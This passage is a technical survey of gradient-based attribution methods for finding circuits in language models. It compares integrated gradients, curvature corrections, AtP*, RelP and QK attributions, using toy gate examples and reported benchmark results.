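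*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to circuits built from AND gates, OR gates and gates that add their inputs. Noising can't recover complete OR gates, and denoising can't recover complete AND gates. The paper also proves that the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour as well as possible contains only one edge from each OR gate, so a circuit can pass the usual test while leaving out redundant causes.

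Gradients depend on the starting point in the same way. At u1 = u2 = 0, the slope of OR with respect to each input is 1, so the straight-line estimate for switching on either one is 1. At u1 = u2 = 1, both slopes are 0, so the estimate for switching either one off is 0.

### Averaging the slope along a path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates the problem with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is the same cap that OR applies to its sum. It rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient on the flat part gives x no credit for the rise. The paper's solution, integrated gradients, starts from a *baseline*, such as all features at zero, and averages the slope along a path from there to the actual activations:

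score of u = (u − baseline value of u) × (average of ∂d/∂u along the path)

The path is usually a straight line. If d changes continuously, the scores of all the features that move add up to the change in d, a property called completeness. Corners cause no difficulty on an ordinary path because it crosses them only at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) shows that the scores for networks with ReLUs match those for smooth approximations of those networks.

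The result depends on which features move. One can raise a single feature from zero and keep the others at their actual values, or raise all of them together:

| Case | Feature | Gradient times activation | Only this feature moves | All move together from zero | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INHIBITION, u1 = 1, u2 = 1 | u1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | u2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND, u1 = 3, u2 = 0.5 | u1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.14 | 2.5 |
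| | u2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| OR, u1 = 1, u2 = 1 | u1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | u2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

When only u2 moves, INHIBITION has a slope of −2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the score is −1. For AND, the slope with respect to u1 is 0 until u1 reaches 0.5, then 1 until u1 reaches 3, so the score is 3 × 2.5/3 = 2.5. For OR, when both features rise together, their sum reaches the cap halfway, and each gets half the credit.

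In practice, one averages the slope over a few points. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues use, u1 in the AND case would be 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The slope is 1 at eight of these points, so the score would be 2.4 instead of 2.5.

Integrating gradients while moving one feature at a time always gives that feature's ablation effect, because of completeness. But this has little practical value, since it takes several backward passes per feature to approximate what one forward pass without the feature gives exactly. Integrated gradients save compute only when many features share the same path. Marks and colleagues can treat all nodes that don't depend on one another in parallel, so the number of passes they need grows with the number of points on the path and the depth of the network, but not with the number of features in a layer.

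The shared path finds both causes of OR, which single ablations miss, but it gives the wrong ablation effects for AND and doesn't detect the suppression in INHIBITION.

### The baseline and path choose the question

The score for INHIBITION is zero because the feature is off when u1 and u2 are both 0, when both are 1, and everywhere on the line between, so there is no change to explain. If the baseline is instead a prompt on which u1 is 1 and u2 is 0, INHIBITION fires at the baseline, and the shared path gives u2 a score of −1. The attribution now explains why the feature is off on this prompt but fires on the baseline prompt.

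Even with the same baseline, the attributions depend on the order in which the inputs change. In the AND example, starting from zero and switching on u1 first attributes 2 to u1 and 0.5 to u2. Switching on u2 first attributes 2.5 to u1 and 0 to u2. The straight path attributes 2.14 to u1 and 0.36 to u2. All three splits add up to 2.5, and nothing in the network makes one more correct than the others.

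Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They ask researchers to report the baseline and path along with the scores. The survey covers attributing predictions to a model's inputs, but the same choices arise when the inputs are SAE features.

Changing the order in which features are switched on can also reveal suppression from an all-zero baseline. If u1 comes on first, INHIBITION rises to 1, and switching on u2 brings it back to 0. If u2 comes on first, INHIBITION stays at 0 through both steps. Averaged over the two orders, u1 gets +0.5 and u2 gets −0.5. The total is still zero, but u2's negative score shows the suppression.

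The basic form of DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), replaces each nonlinearity's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from a reference. For OR, the sum of the inputs goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and each input gets 0.5. The basic form still gives 0 for INHIBITION, but a variant called RevealCancel treats positive and negative contributions separately and averages their effects over the two orders in which they can be added. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* objects that methods built on such ratios can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

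### Gains over plain gradients

Marks and colleagues compared plain and integrated gradient estimates with exact effects on 30 prompts in which a verb must agree with a subject on the other side of a relative clause. For SAE features and errors in Pythia-70M, plain gradients were mostly accurate, but they underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much closer to the exact effects there. The paper shows these results in scatter plots and gives no summary number for the error. The comparison measures effects on the model's output, so it supports the scores for nodes more directly than those for edges between features.

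Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the idea to the links between attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. Their method, EAP-IG, takes gradients throughout the network for each of five blends of the original and corrupted prompts' token embeddings. They judged the resulting circuits by *faithfulness*, the share of the model's performance that remains when every link outside the circuit carries activations from the corrupted prompt.

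When the model had to name the country for a given capital, EAP-IG's circuits were at least 0.2 more faithful than those from plain gradients at every circuit size. When it had to fill in a year later than a given one, the difference was about 0.1. Plain gradients failed most clearly on subject-verb agreement, where they scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. Without that edge, the circuits didn't work at all until they had 1,000 edges. But when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

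It is less clear that EAP-IG scores individual edges more accurately than plain gradients do. On every task, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching, higher than that of plain gradients. But its absolute errors weren't consistently smaller, and plain gradients ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG's advantage was mostly among the 50 or so highest-ranked edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

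Blending the prompts also makes more targets usable, such as the distance between the model's current and original outputs, which has a gradient of zero on the original prompt but not on a blend. With this target, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges for a task about naming the category a thing belongs to. Circuits from exact patching were never as faithful, which made Hanna and colleagues suspicious, because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that the model uses but that lower its performance.

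### Can integrated gradients fail in flat regions too?

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one edge in the name-completion task and found that its gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. They therefore replaced the straight path with one that moves, at each step, in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. This improved faithfulness by up to 17.7% across six tasks.

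Zero is the right contribution from a flat stretch, because the output doesn't change there. But with only five points, few land where the slope is changing, so taking more points would also help. A drawback of the bent path is that the scores no longer have to add up to the total change, because Zhang and colleagues multiply the average gradient along it by the straight-line difference between the two activations.

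Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, make a more basic objection. Their example is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), with both inputs at 0 and both baselines at −1. Integrated gradients give both inputs a score of 0 because the preactivation is negative along the whole path from baseline to input. Yet raising x1 to 2.1, with x2 still at 0, would raise the output to 0.1.

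The arithmetic is right, but the output is zero at both ends of the path, so there is again no change to explain. Testing whether an input would matter if it were larger requires a path that ends where the function is no longer flat.

Their own method scores a prompt's tokens by combining how attention carries information from each token, the second derivatives of the prediction, and how much the prediction changes when the token is masked. The second derivatives would not help in this example, because they are also zero wherever a ReLU is flat. They help only a little with smooth functions. For softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is a rounded ReLU, raising z from −5 to 2 increases the output by 2.12. Extrapolating from the slope at −5 gives an increase of 0.05, and adding the curvature brings this to 0.21, a tenth of the true value.

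HETA nevertheless beat integrated gradients by a wide margin. On one test with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, which perturbs tokens according to their scores, it got 10.3 against 1.87. Masking a token is a form of ablation, so HETA's masking step should help on such a test. Pramanik and colleagues found that every component of HETA contributed, but the test measures effects of tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about features. The results of another test are hard to interpret because the paper reports values up to 5.10, even though HETA's scores are never negative and the paper normalises them to sum to one, which should cap the result at 1.

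### Adding the curvature

Second derivatives are much more useful when the function bends gently over the whole change. The corrected estimate of an ablation effect is

d(u) − d(0) ≈ u · ∂d/∂u − ½ · u² · ∂²d/∂u²

If d = u² and u = 3, gradient times activation is 18, but the ablation effect is 9. The second-order Taylor term subtracts the extra 9.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply this to patching attention heads and neurons. The curvature has to include everything between the patched component and the output. In their measurements, this full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature made the estimates far worse, with errors above 750%.

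They compute the network's curvature along the direction of the change with one extra backward pass, which avoids building the full matrix of second derivatives. For large changes, they divide the path into steps and correct each one. The table shows some of their results for attention heads on name completion and factual recall. Errors are averaged over the five heads with the largest exact effects and given as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

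| Model and task | Plain gradient | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

A single correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, because the change was too large for an approximation around one point. Five corrected steps need as many backward passes as integrated gradients with ten points and give nearly the same results.

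The remaining errors are puzzling. Zhang and Wang give each head its own path, so integrated gradients should converge to the exact effect as the number of points grows. But on Pythia-410M, the error was still 18.8% with about 40 backward passes per head, no better than with ten. Unless the slope changes in extremely narrow stretches, something other than the number of points must be causing this error.

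Correcting the scores can still recover components that plain gradients miss. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest exact effect, but the plain gradient underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The corrected score ranked it 12th.

The compute is harder to justify, because for a single head the correction seems to take more of it than the exact patching it replaces. Each head needs its own two backward passes, or ten with five steps, while patching the head exactly takes one forward pass.

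Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only doubtful estimates, which they identify by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the plain estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. Computing this ratio also requires computing the correction first. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* instead measures a few components exactly and uses their errors to adjust the other estimates. Its comparisons include the compute used for those measurements. It also notes that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit when many are changed at once.

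The correction doesn't help at a ReLU's corner because the second derivative is zero on both sides, so it leaves all three cases in the small example unchanged. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth function. The activation functions in most current language models are smooth, but the thresholds in an SAE are not. Zhang and Wang leave the effect of ReLU and TopK encoders to future work.

### Jumps and rivals

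At its threshold, a JumpReLU feature's activation jumps from zero to the value of its preactivation. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and two upstream features contribute 0.5 each, so the downstream feature's preactivation and activation are both 1. Removing either upstream feature lowers the preactivation to 0.5, below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0 and the ablation effect of each upstream feature is 1.

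Gradient times activation gives each upstream feature only 0.5. Integrated gradients give a lower score, even if only one feature moves. As that feature's contribution rises from 0 to 0.5, the preactivation rises from 0.5 to 1. The slope is 1 only above 0.6, so the score is 0.4. The missing 0.6 is the jump, which doesn't appear in the gradient at any point. Completeness holds only for functions without jumps, so using more integration points can't fix this.

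As with suppression, the fix is to calculate the preactivation with and without the upstream feature and apply the threshold rule to both. This is exact if the preactivation is linear in the upstream features. With an MLP in between, the predicted preactivation may be wrong, and near the threshold even a small error can change whether the feature is predicted to be on or off.

Whether a TopK feature fires depends on other features' preactivations as well as its own. Suppose an SAE keeps only the largest preactivation. Feature d has a preactivation of 2, which doesn't depend on the upstream feature u, and feature r has a preactivation of 3u. When u is 1, r's preactivation is 3, so the SAE keeps r and d is off. Ablating u lowers r's preactivation to 0, and d fires with an activation of 2. The ablation effect of u on d is therefore 0 − 2 = −2.

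Plain gradients and integrated gradients both give this link a score of 0, because d is 2 until u reaches two-thirds and 0 after that, with a slope of zero on both sides of the jump. d's preactivation never changes, so using it as the target doesn't help. One has to predict the preactivations of all the features that might be selected, including inactive ones, and then redo the selection. Li does this with derivative-based predictions, although rerunning the block is exact and, for a few interventions on a GPU, faster.

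Even an exact ablation doesn't show whether an effect like this comes from the language model. In the example, u has no influence on how strongly the model's activations match d. It switches d off only because the SAE allows just one active feature. If ablating u changes d's activation but not its preactivation, the suppression comes from the SAE's selection rule, and the language model may contain no such link.

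## Attention, normalisation and paths that cancel

Unlike a ReLU, which acts on one number at a time, attention and normalisation act on many numbers together, so removing one feature can change how the network processes all the others. Both can make gradients misleading. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by holding attention weights and normalisation scales fixed, but this leaves out part of the computation.

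### When attention saturates

For each token, an attention head computes a score for that token and every earlier one. The softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

weight of token i = exp(score of i) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

With only two tokens, A and B, the weight on A depends on the difference between their scores:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

The slope of α with respect to A's score is α(1 − α). This is 0.25 when A gets half of the head's attention, about 0.01 when A gets 99%, and about 0.0001 when A gets 99.99%. The more a head's attention is concentrated on one token, the less a small change in any score affects how that attention is distributed.

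Suppose an upstream feature u at token A has an activation of 10 and adds 10 to A's attention score, which would otherwise be 0. Token B has a score of 4. The head copies a value of 1 from A and 0 from B into a downstream feature d, so d equals A's attention weight α. A's score is 6 higher than B's, so α is 0.998. If we remove u, A's score is 4 lower than B's, and α drops to 0.018.

| Estimate of u's effect on d | Value |
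|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.025 |
| The same, with one curvature correction | 0.147 |
| Ablation effect | 0.980 |

The gradient estimate is 40 times too small, although u is the reason the head attends to A. The curvature correction that Zhang and Wang use improves the estimate, but it is still less than a sixth of the true effect. Their error bounds cover the softmax, which is smooth but can still be very flat.

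The slope also underestimates the effect of raising the lower score, B's. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). B's weight is 0.0025, and log(1/0.0025) is 6, the size of the gap. A feature that added 7 to B's score would give B 73% of the attention, but the slope predicts a gain of less than 2 percentage points.

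Gradients work much better for what a head copies. If another feature at A changes the copied value, d changes by α times that amount, so the relationship is exactly linear. When attention is saturated, a graph of gradient scores can therefore accurately describe what the head copied but almost completely miss the features that made it attend to A.

### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues identify saturation and cancellation between paths as the two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Their method, AtP*, adds a fix for each.

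The repair for saturation is to recompute the softmax instead of approximating it with a straight line. To estimate the effect of patching a head's query (the vector that the attending token contributes to the score):

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the queries and keys. A key is the vector that the attended token contributes.
2. Combine the query from the other prompt with the original keys, and compute the new attention weights.
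3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

In the two-token case, the same approach gives the exact effect, 0.980, because removing u lowers the weight on A by 0.980 and d changes by 1 for each unit of weight. In a real model, the approach would still use a linear approximation for everything after the attention weights.

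Keys require more care because changing one key affects the attention of every later token. Recomputing all the weights for each key would take work proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But when one score changes, the weights on the other tokens keep the same proportions to each other, so the changed token's new weight determines the rest. The work then grows only with the square of the length. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

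The experiments patch queries, keys, values, head outputs and neurons, not SAE features. Kramár and colleagues also sketch a version for edges. When the target is a neuron, for instance, they estimate the change in its preactivation linearly and then apply the actual activation function. The repair for suppressed ReLU features in the previous section uses the same idea.

### Paths that cancel

Now suppose that u raises d by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.98 through a later layer. The total effect is 0.02. If the gradient is exact for the direct path and overstates the indirect one by 2%, the estimate is

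1 − 0.98 × 1.02 = 0.0004

Suppose an upstream feature has a direct effect of 1 on a downstream feature and an indirect effect of −0.98. The total effect is 0.02, which is 50 times too small as an estimate of the direct effect, even if the gradient estimates each path accurately. Because the total is so small compared with the effects that cancel, understating the indirect effect by just 2% raises the estimated total to 0.04, about double its true value.

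AtP* handles this with *GradDrop*, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, so that only paths that avoid the layer count. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. For a model with L layers, the score is

(sum of the absolute estimates over all L passes) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

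Pythia-12B has 36 layers. If the cancelling path runs through just one of them, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 34 passes gives 0.0004 as before. The score is therefore 1.0136 / 35 = 0.029, which is large enough for a researcher to notice the component. This is close to the true value of 0.02 only by coincidence, because the same paths would score 0.091 in a 12-layer model. GradDrop therefore ranks candidates but does not estimate their effects.

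To test whether cancellation caused the misses that GradDrop corrected, Kramár and colleagues checked three neurons whose rankings had improved dramatically. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so other paths must have cancelled most of it. The median ratio among components with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains that case, it must have been between two indirect paths.

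Kramár and colleagues recommend against using GradDrop for edges. The two paths in the example already appear as different edges, so a graph of direct effects can show both. However, the usual pruning rule for attribution graphs takes absolute values, so it would assign u a high influence on d even though removing u would hardly change d.

### What the repairs achieve

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on four Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model has to name the country of Barcelona or Beijing. In another, it has to complete a sentence with the right name, and a third pair consists of random text. They also used 120 pairs for the name task and 100 pairs where the correct next word is "a" or "an". They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used to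 check candidates by patching.

This count penalises missed components much more than false alarms. The alternatives were patching components in random order, patching them in blocks, and patching many random subsets to estimate each component's contribution. Plain attribution patching beat all of these, and AtP* did better still. The paper also gives each method a single score for its compute, relative to checking the components in the ideal order. Full AtP* scores worse than the softmax repair alone because GradDrop adds backward passes, even though GradDrop helps avoid misses.

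For attention components in Pythia-12B on the country prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop mainly raised the ranking of a few neurons that plain gradients had placed far too low. It takes much more compute, with up to 36 extra backward passes in Pythia-12B, or about half that if one reuses intermediate results. Cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt, so averaging over many prompts makes GradDrop less useful. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP* for single pairs of prompts, and for larger sets, only recomputing the softmax for attention components and using plain gradients for neurons.

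Kramár and colleagues' results concern rankings, and they did not measure how closely the estimated effects matched the true ones in size. AtP* also did noticeably worse on the name task when they copied activations from the original prompt into the corrupted one instead of the reverse, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

### Bounding what the search missed

Even after both repairs, an important component could still rank low. Kramár and colleagues set aside the highest-ranked components (1,024 in their example) and estimate how large an effect any of the others could have.

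They repeatedly patch a random subset of components, including each with a probability of 1% or 3%. For every component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects simply add up, the difference is an unbiased estimate of that component's own effect. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effects of all the components not set aside, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%, and more samples tighten this limit.

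The limit applies to components patched one at a time. In the OR gate from earlier sections, with both inputs on, patching either input off alone does nothing, but patching both off lowers the output by 1. If each input is in 3% of the subsets, the method estimates an effect of 0.03 for each. That is close to the correct single effect of zero, but it doesn't show that the two inputs together fully determine the output. With interactions like this, the bias equals the inclusion probability times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others.

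### How normalisation couples features

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, which depends on every feature that has written to the stream. Removing one feature therefore rescales what the next layer reads from all the others.

A two-dimensional example shows how this affects gradients. The stream is divided by its length, since using the root mean square would only multiply everything by a constant. Feature A writes (10, 0) and feature B writes (0, 1), so the stream is (10, 1), with length 10.05. One downstream feature reads the first number after normalisation, and another reads the second. The table shows three measures of A's effect on them.

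| What the feature reads | Its activation | Ablation effect of A | Gradient times activation | The same, with the divisor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| Second number | 0.100 | −0.900 | −0.099 | 0 |

The ordinary gradient almost entirely misses A's effect on the feature that reads it, because making A slightly larger lengthens the stream almost as much as it raises the first number, so the ratio hardly changes. Freezing the divisor gives the right answer here, but it completely misses A's effect on the feature that reads B. A suppresses that feature only by making the stream longer. Without A, the stream is (0, 1), and the feature goes from 0.1 to 1.

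Freezing the divisor assumes that the change doesn't alter the stream's length. Kramár and colleagues compared the two approximations in a toy model that only normalises. Freezing helps when the original and patched vectors have the same length, or when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees, barring some unusual cases. It usually makes the estimate worse when the two vectors are close together.

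Removing one SAE feature usually changes the stream much less than removing A did in the example. The ordinary gradient should then be more accurate than one computed with the divisor frozen, because it includes the small change in the stream's length. Attribution graphs freeze the divisor anyway, to keep their edges linear.

Normalisation may not be the main source of error in attribution patching, although Nanda called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" and suggested freezing it when patching large pieces such as the whole residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared two similarly fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small, one with normalisation and one without. Attribution patching on the residual stream was no more accurate in the model without normalisation. The error in that model apparently comes from attention and the MLPs, which are still nonlinear.

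### Replacing slopes with propagation rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change the backward pass itself. Their method, relevance patching, borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that explains a network's output by dividing it among the inputs, layer by layer. The score has the same form as in attribution patching:

RelP score = (u_patch − u) × propagation coefficient

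The coefficient replaces the gradient. One still computes it with a single backward pass, but some operations follow special rules:

| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as constant |
| Activation function of the form x · g(x), such as GELU or SiLU | Treat g(x) as constant |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Product of two computed numbers, as in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient |
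| Attention (optional) | Treat the attention weights as constant |

The RelP rule for activation functions replaces the slope at the current input with the ratio of output to input. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, shows why this can help. Its minimum is at an input of about −0.75, where the output is −0.17 and the slope is zero. Changing the input to zero raises the output to zero, so the effect of the input is −0.17. Gradient times activation estimates this effect as 0, while the RelP rule gives the exact value.

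For an ordinary ReLU, however, the ratio equals the slope, which is 1 above zero and 0 below. RelP therefore changes nothing in the AND, OR and INHIBITION examples. It still misses the suppression of a ReLU feature that is off.

The halving rule makes the scores add up to the output, but it can move individual scores further from the ablation effects. If a gated MLP computes (3u) × (2u) and u = 1, the output is 6, but gradient times activation gives 12. Halving that gives 6, which is also the ablation effect. But if u affects only one factor, as in 3 × (2u), the ordinary gradient already gives the ablation effect of 6, and halving it gives 3. The other 3 goes to whatever produced the first factor.

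Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with actual patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the name-completion task. The table gives the correlation for five of the eight models, with plain attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
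| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

The jump from 0.006 to 0.956 on GPT-2 large is the most striking result, but it isn't typical. RelP helps most with MLP outputs and the residual stream. Plain gradients already worked well for attention outputs in most models, and on GPT-2 small they did slightly better than RelP. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP was better than plain gradients everywhere but matched patching only moderately well.

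These results don't test the attention rule, which the experiments left out, and they concern the outputs of whole layers. For single SAE features, the evidence comes from subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with ten-step integrated gradients.

### One backward pass or ten

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied RelP to Llama 3.1 8B, freezing both the attention weights and the normalisation. On the subject-verb agreement task, a circuit of around 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating those neurons removed almost all of it. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and found smaller circuits in almost every setting.

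Two changes closed the gap between neurons and SAE features. The first was to use the MLP's neurons themselves. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Switching to neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. The second change was to use RelP, which closed the rest of the gap. For SAE features, RelP was only slightly better than integrated gradients at MLP outputs and no better in the residual stream, so these results support using RelP on neurons more strongly than on features.

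Arora and colleagues also scored edges, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They isolated direct effects with stop-gradients at the MLPs in between. Graphs of direct effects were more faithful than graphs of total effects at the same size, and reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

RelP has less of an advantage on larger components. On a benchmark for finding circuits of attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1, both RelP and plain gradients had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for a version of integrated gradients. RelP was also no faster than plain gradients, since both need only one backward pass.

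RelP scores still need checking. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use them only to choose candidate neurons, which they then test by intervening. They identify attention heads separately, by replacing each head's output and measuring the effect. To test whether a neuron works through a given head, they change the neuron twice, the second time holding fixed what the head copies from the token where they changed the neuron. Any part of the effect that disappears the second time must have gone through the head. In Pythia-1B, they found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the signal for subject-verb agreement.

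### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention weights prevents saturation from distorting the scores, because the backward pass no longer goes through the softmax. But it also removes the features that determined the weights. In the two-token example, a graph with frozen attention would show that d got its value from A but would give u no credit for making the head attend to A.

Freezing attention is still standard practice. Yang and colleagues, for example, do it when tracing circuits in a Gemma 3 model that handles both images and text.

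How much this matters depends on the question. In the *Whose Effect Is It?* experiments, freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of patching a whole state, so most of that effect didn't depend on changes in attention. But a researcher may want to explain the remaining part. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the missing information about attention makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts.

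One of their examples is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from features on "Sally" to the answer. This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why it chose that word from the text.

A graph can also omit which attention heads carried an edge. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced both answers to fairly similar features on "banana", which didn't explain the difference. The edges ran through different heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't.

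### Explaining attention with pairs of features

To recover this information, Kamath and colleagues split up each head's attention score. The score is a product of two vectors, one from the token that is attending (the query side) and one from the token it might attend to (the key side). If SAEs express both as sums of features, multiplying out gives one term for every pair:

score = Σ aᵢ · aⱼ · (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

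Here aᵢ and dᵢ are the activation and direction of a query-side feature, aⱼ and dⱼ are those of a key-side feature, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues call these terms *QK attributions*. They treat any normalisation of the stream before the head reads it as linear.

In the two-token case, suppose a query-side feature q has an activation of 2, and the product of directions for q and u is 0.5. The pair then contributes 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 10, which is A's entire score. Saturation doesn't affect this contribution because the score is computed before the softmax. The contribution belongs to the pair as a whole, since removing either q or u would remove all of it.

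The next step, finding which heads matter for a given edge, is hard in a transcoder graph because influence can pass through several heads in a row. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and a signal can pass through one of them or none at each layer. Across five layers, that gives 13⁵, or about 370,000, possible routes, even before counting the tokens the signal might visit.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, and its *head loading* gives the contribution of each head:

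source activation × target activation × (target direction · what the head copies from the source direction) × attention weight

The downside is that without transcoders the MLPs are no longer linear, so the part of an edge that runs through an MLP may hold only for that prompt. The team also tried SAEs on attention outputs and transcoder-like replacements for attention layers, but these accumulated more reconstruction error, and error nodes came to dominate the graphs.

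### Testing the explanations

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads seem to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from only the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads normally make up for those that stop attending. This would be a real example of direct and indirect effects that partly cancel.

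In the banana example, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of the relevant heads. The heads that respond to a fitting colour then attended less to "banana", the others attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is better evidence than the graph alone because the intervention changed the attention as well as the answer.

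The explanation was less complete for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Heads found the right option through "correct answer" features on "1945", and changing those features confirmed that they mattered. But error nodes obscured most of the input that came from other tokens, so the researchers couldn't explain in detail how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

QK attributions also don't explain the competition between tokens. In the two-token example, q and u would still contribute 10 to A's score if B had a score of 20 and took nearly all the attention. A term that raises every token's score by the same amount has no effect on the attention weights, however large it is. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other tokens' scores, including negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. One could split up the difference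 between a token's score and the average score of the others, which would cancel any term they all share.

Other work looks for a few directions that explain a head's attention, instead of listing pairs of SAE features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, such as one for a word's category.

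### Training models to attend to less

The number of heads behind each edge is also a problem. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduce it by training the model further with a penalty on the number of connections between tokens, while requiring it to predict text almost as well as before. Their version of GPT-2 uses 0.22% of the possible connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

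They then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions and measured each head's contribution to an edge by freezing that head and seeing how much of the edge's score disappeared. The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs within heads to account for 90% of an edge's score. Analysing one graph took minutes instead of hours, because most connections were exactly zero and needed no calculation.

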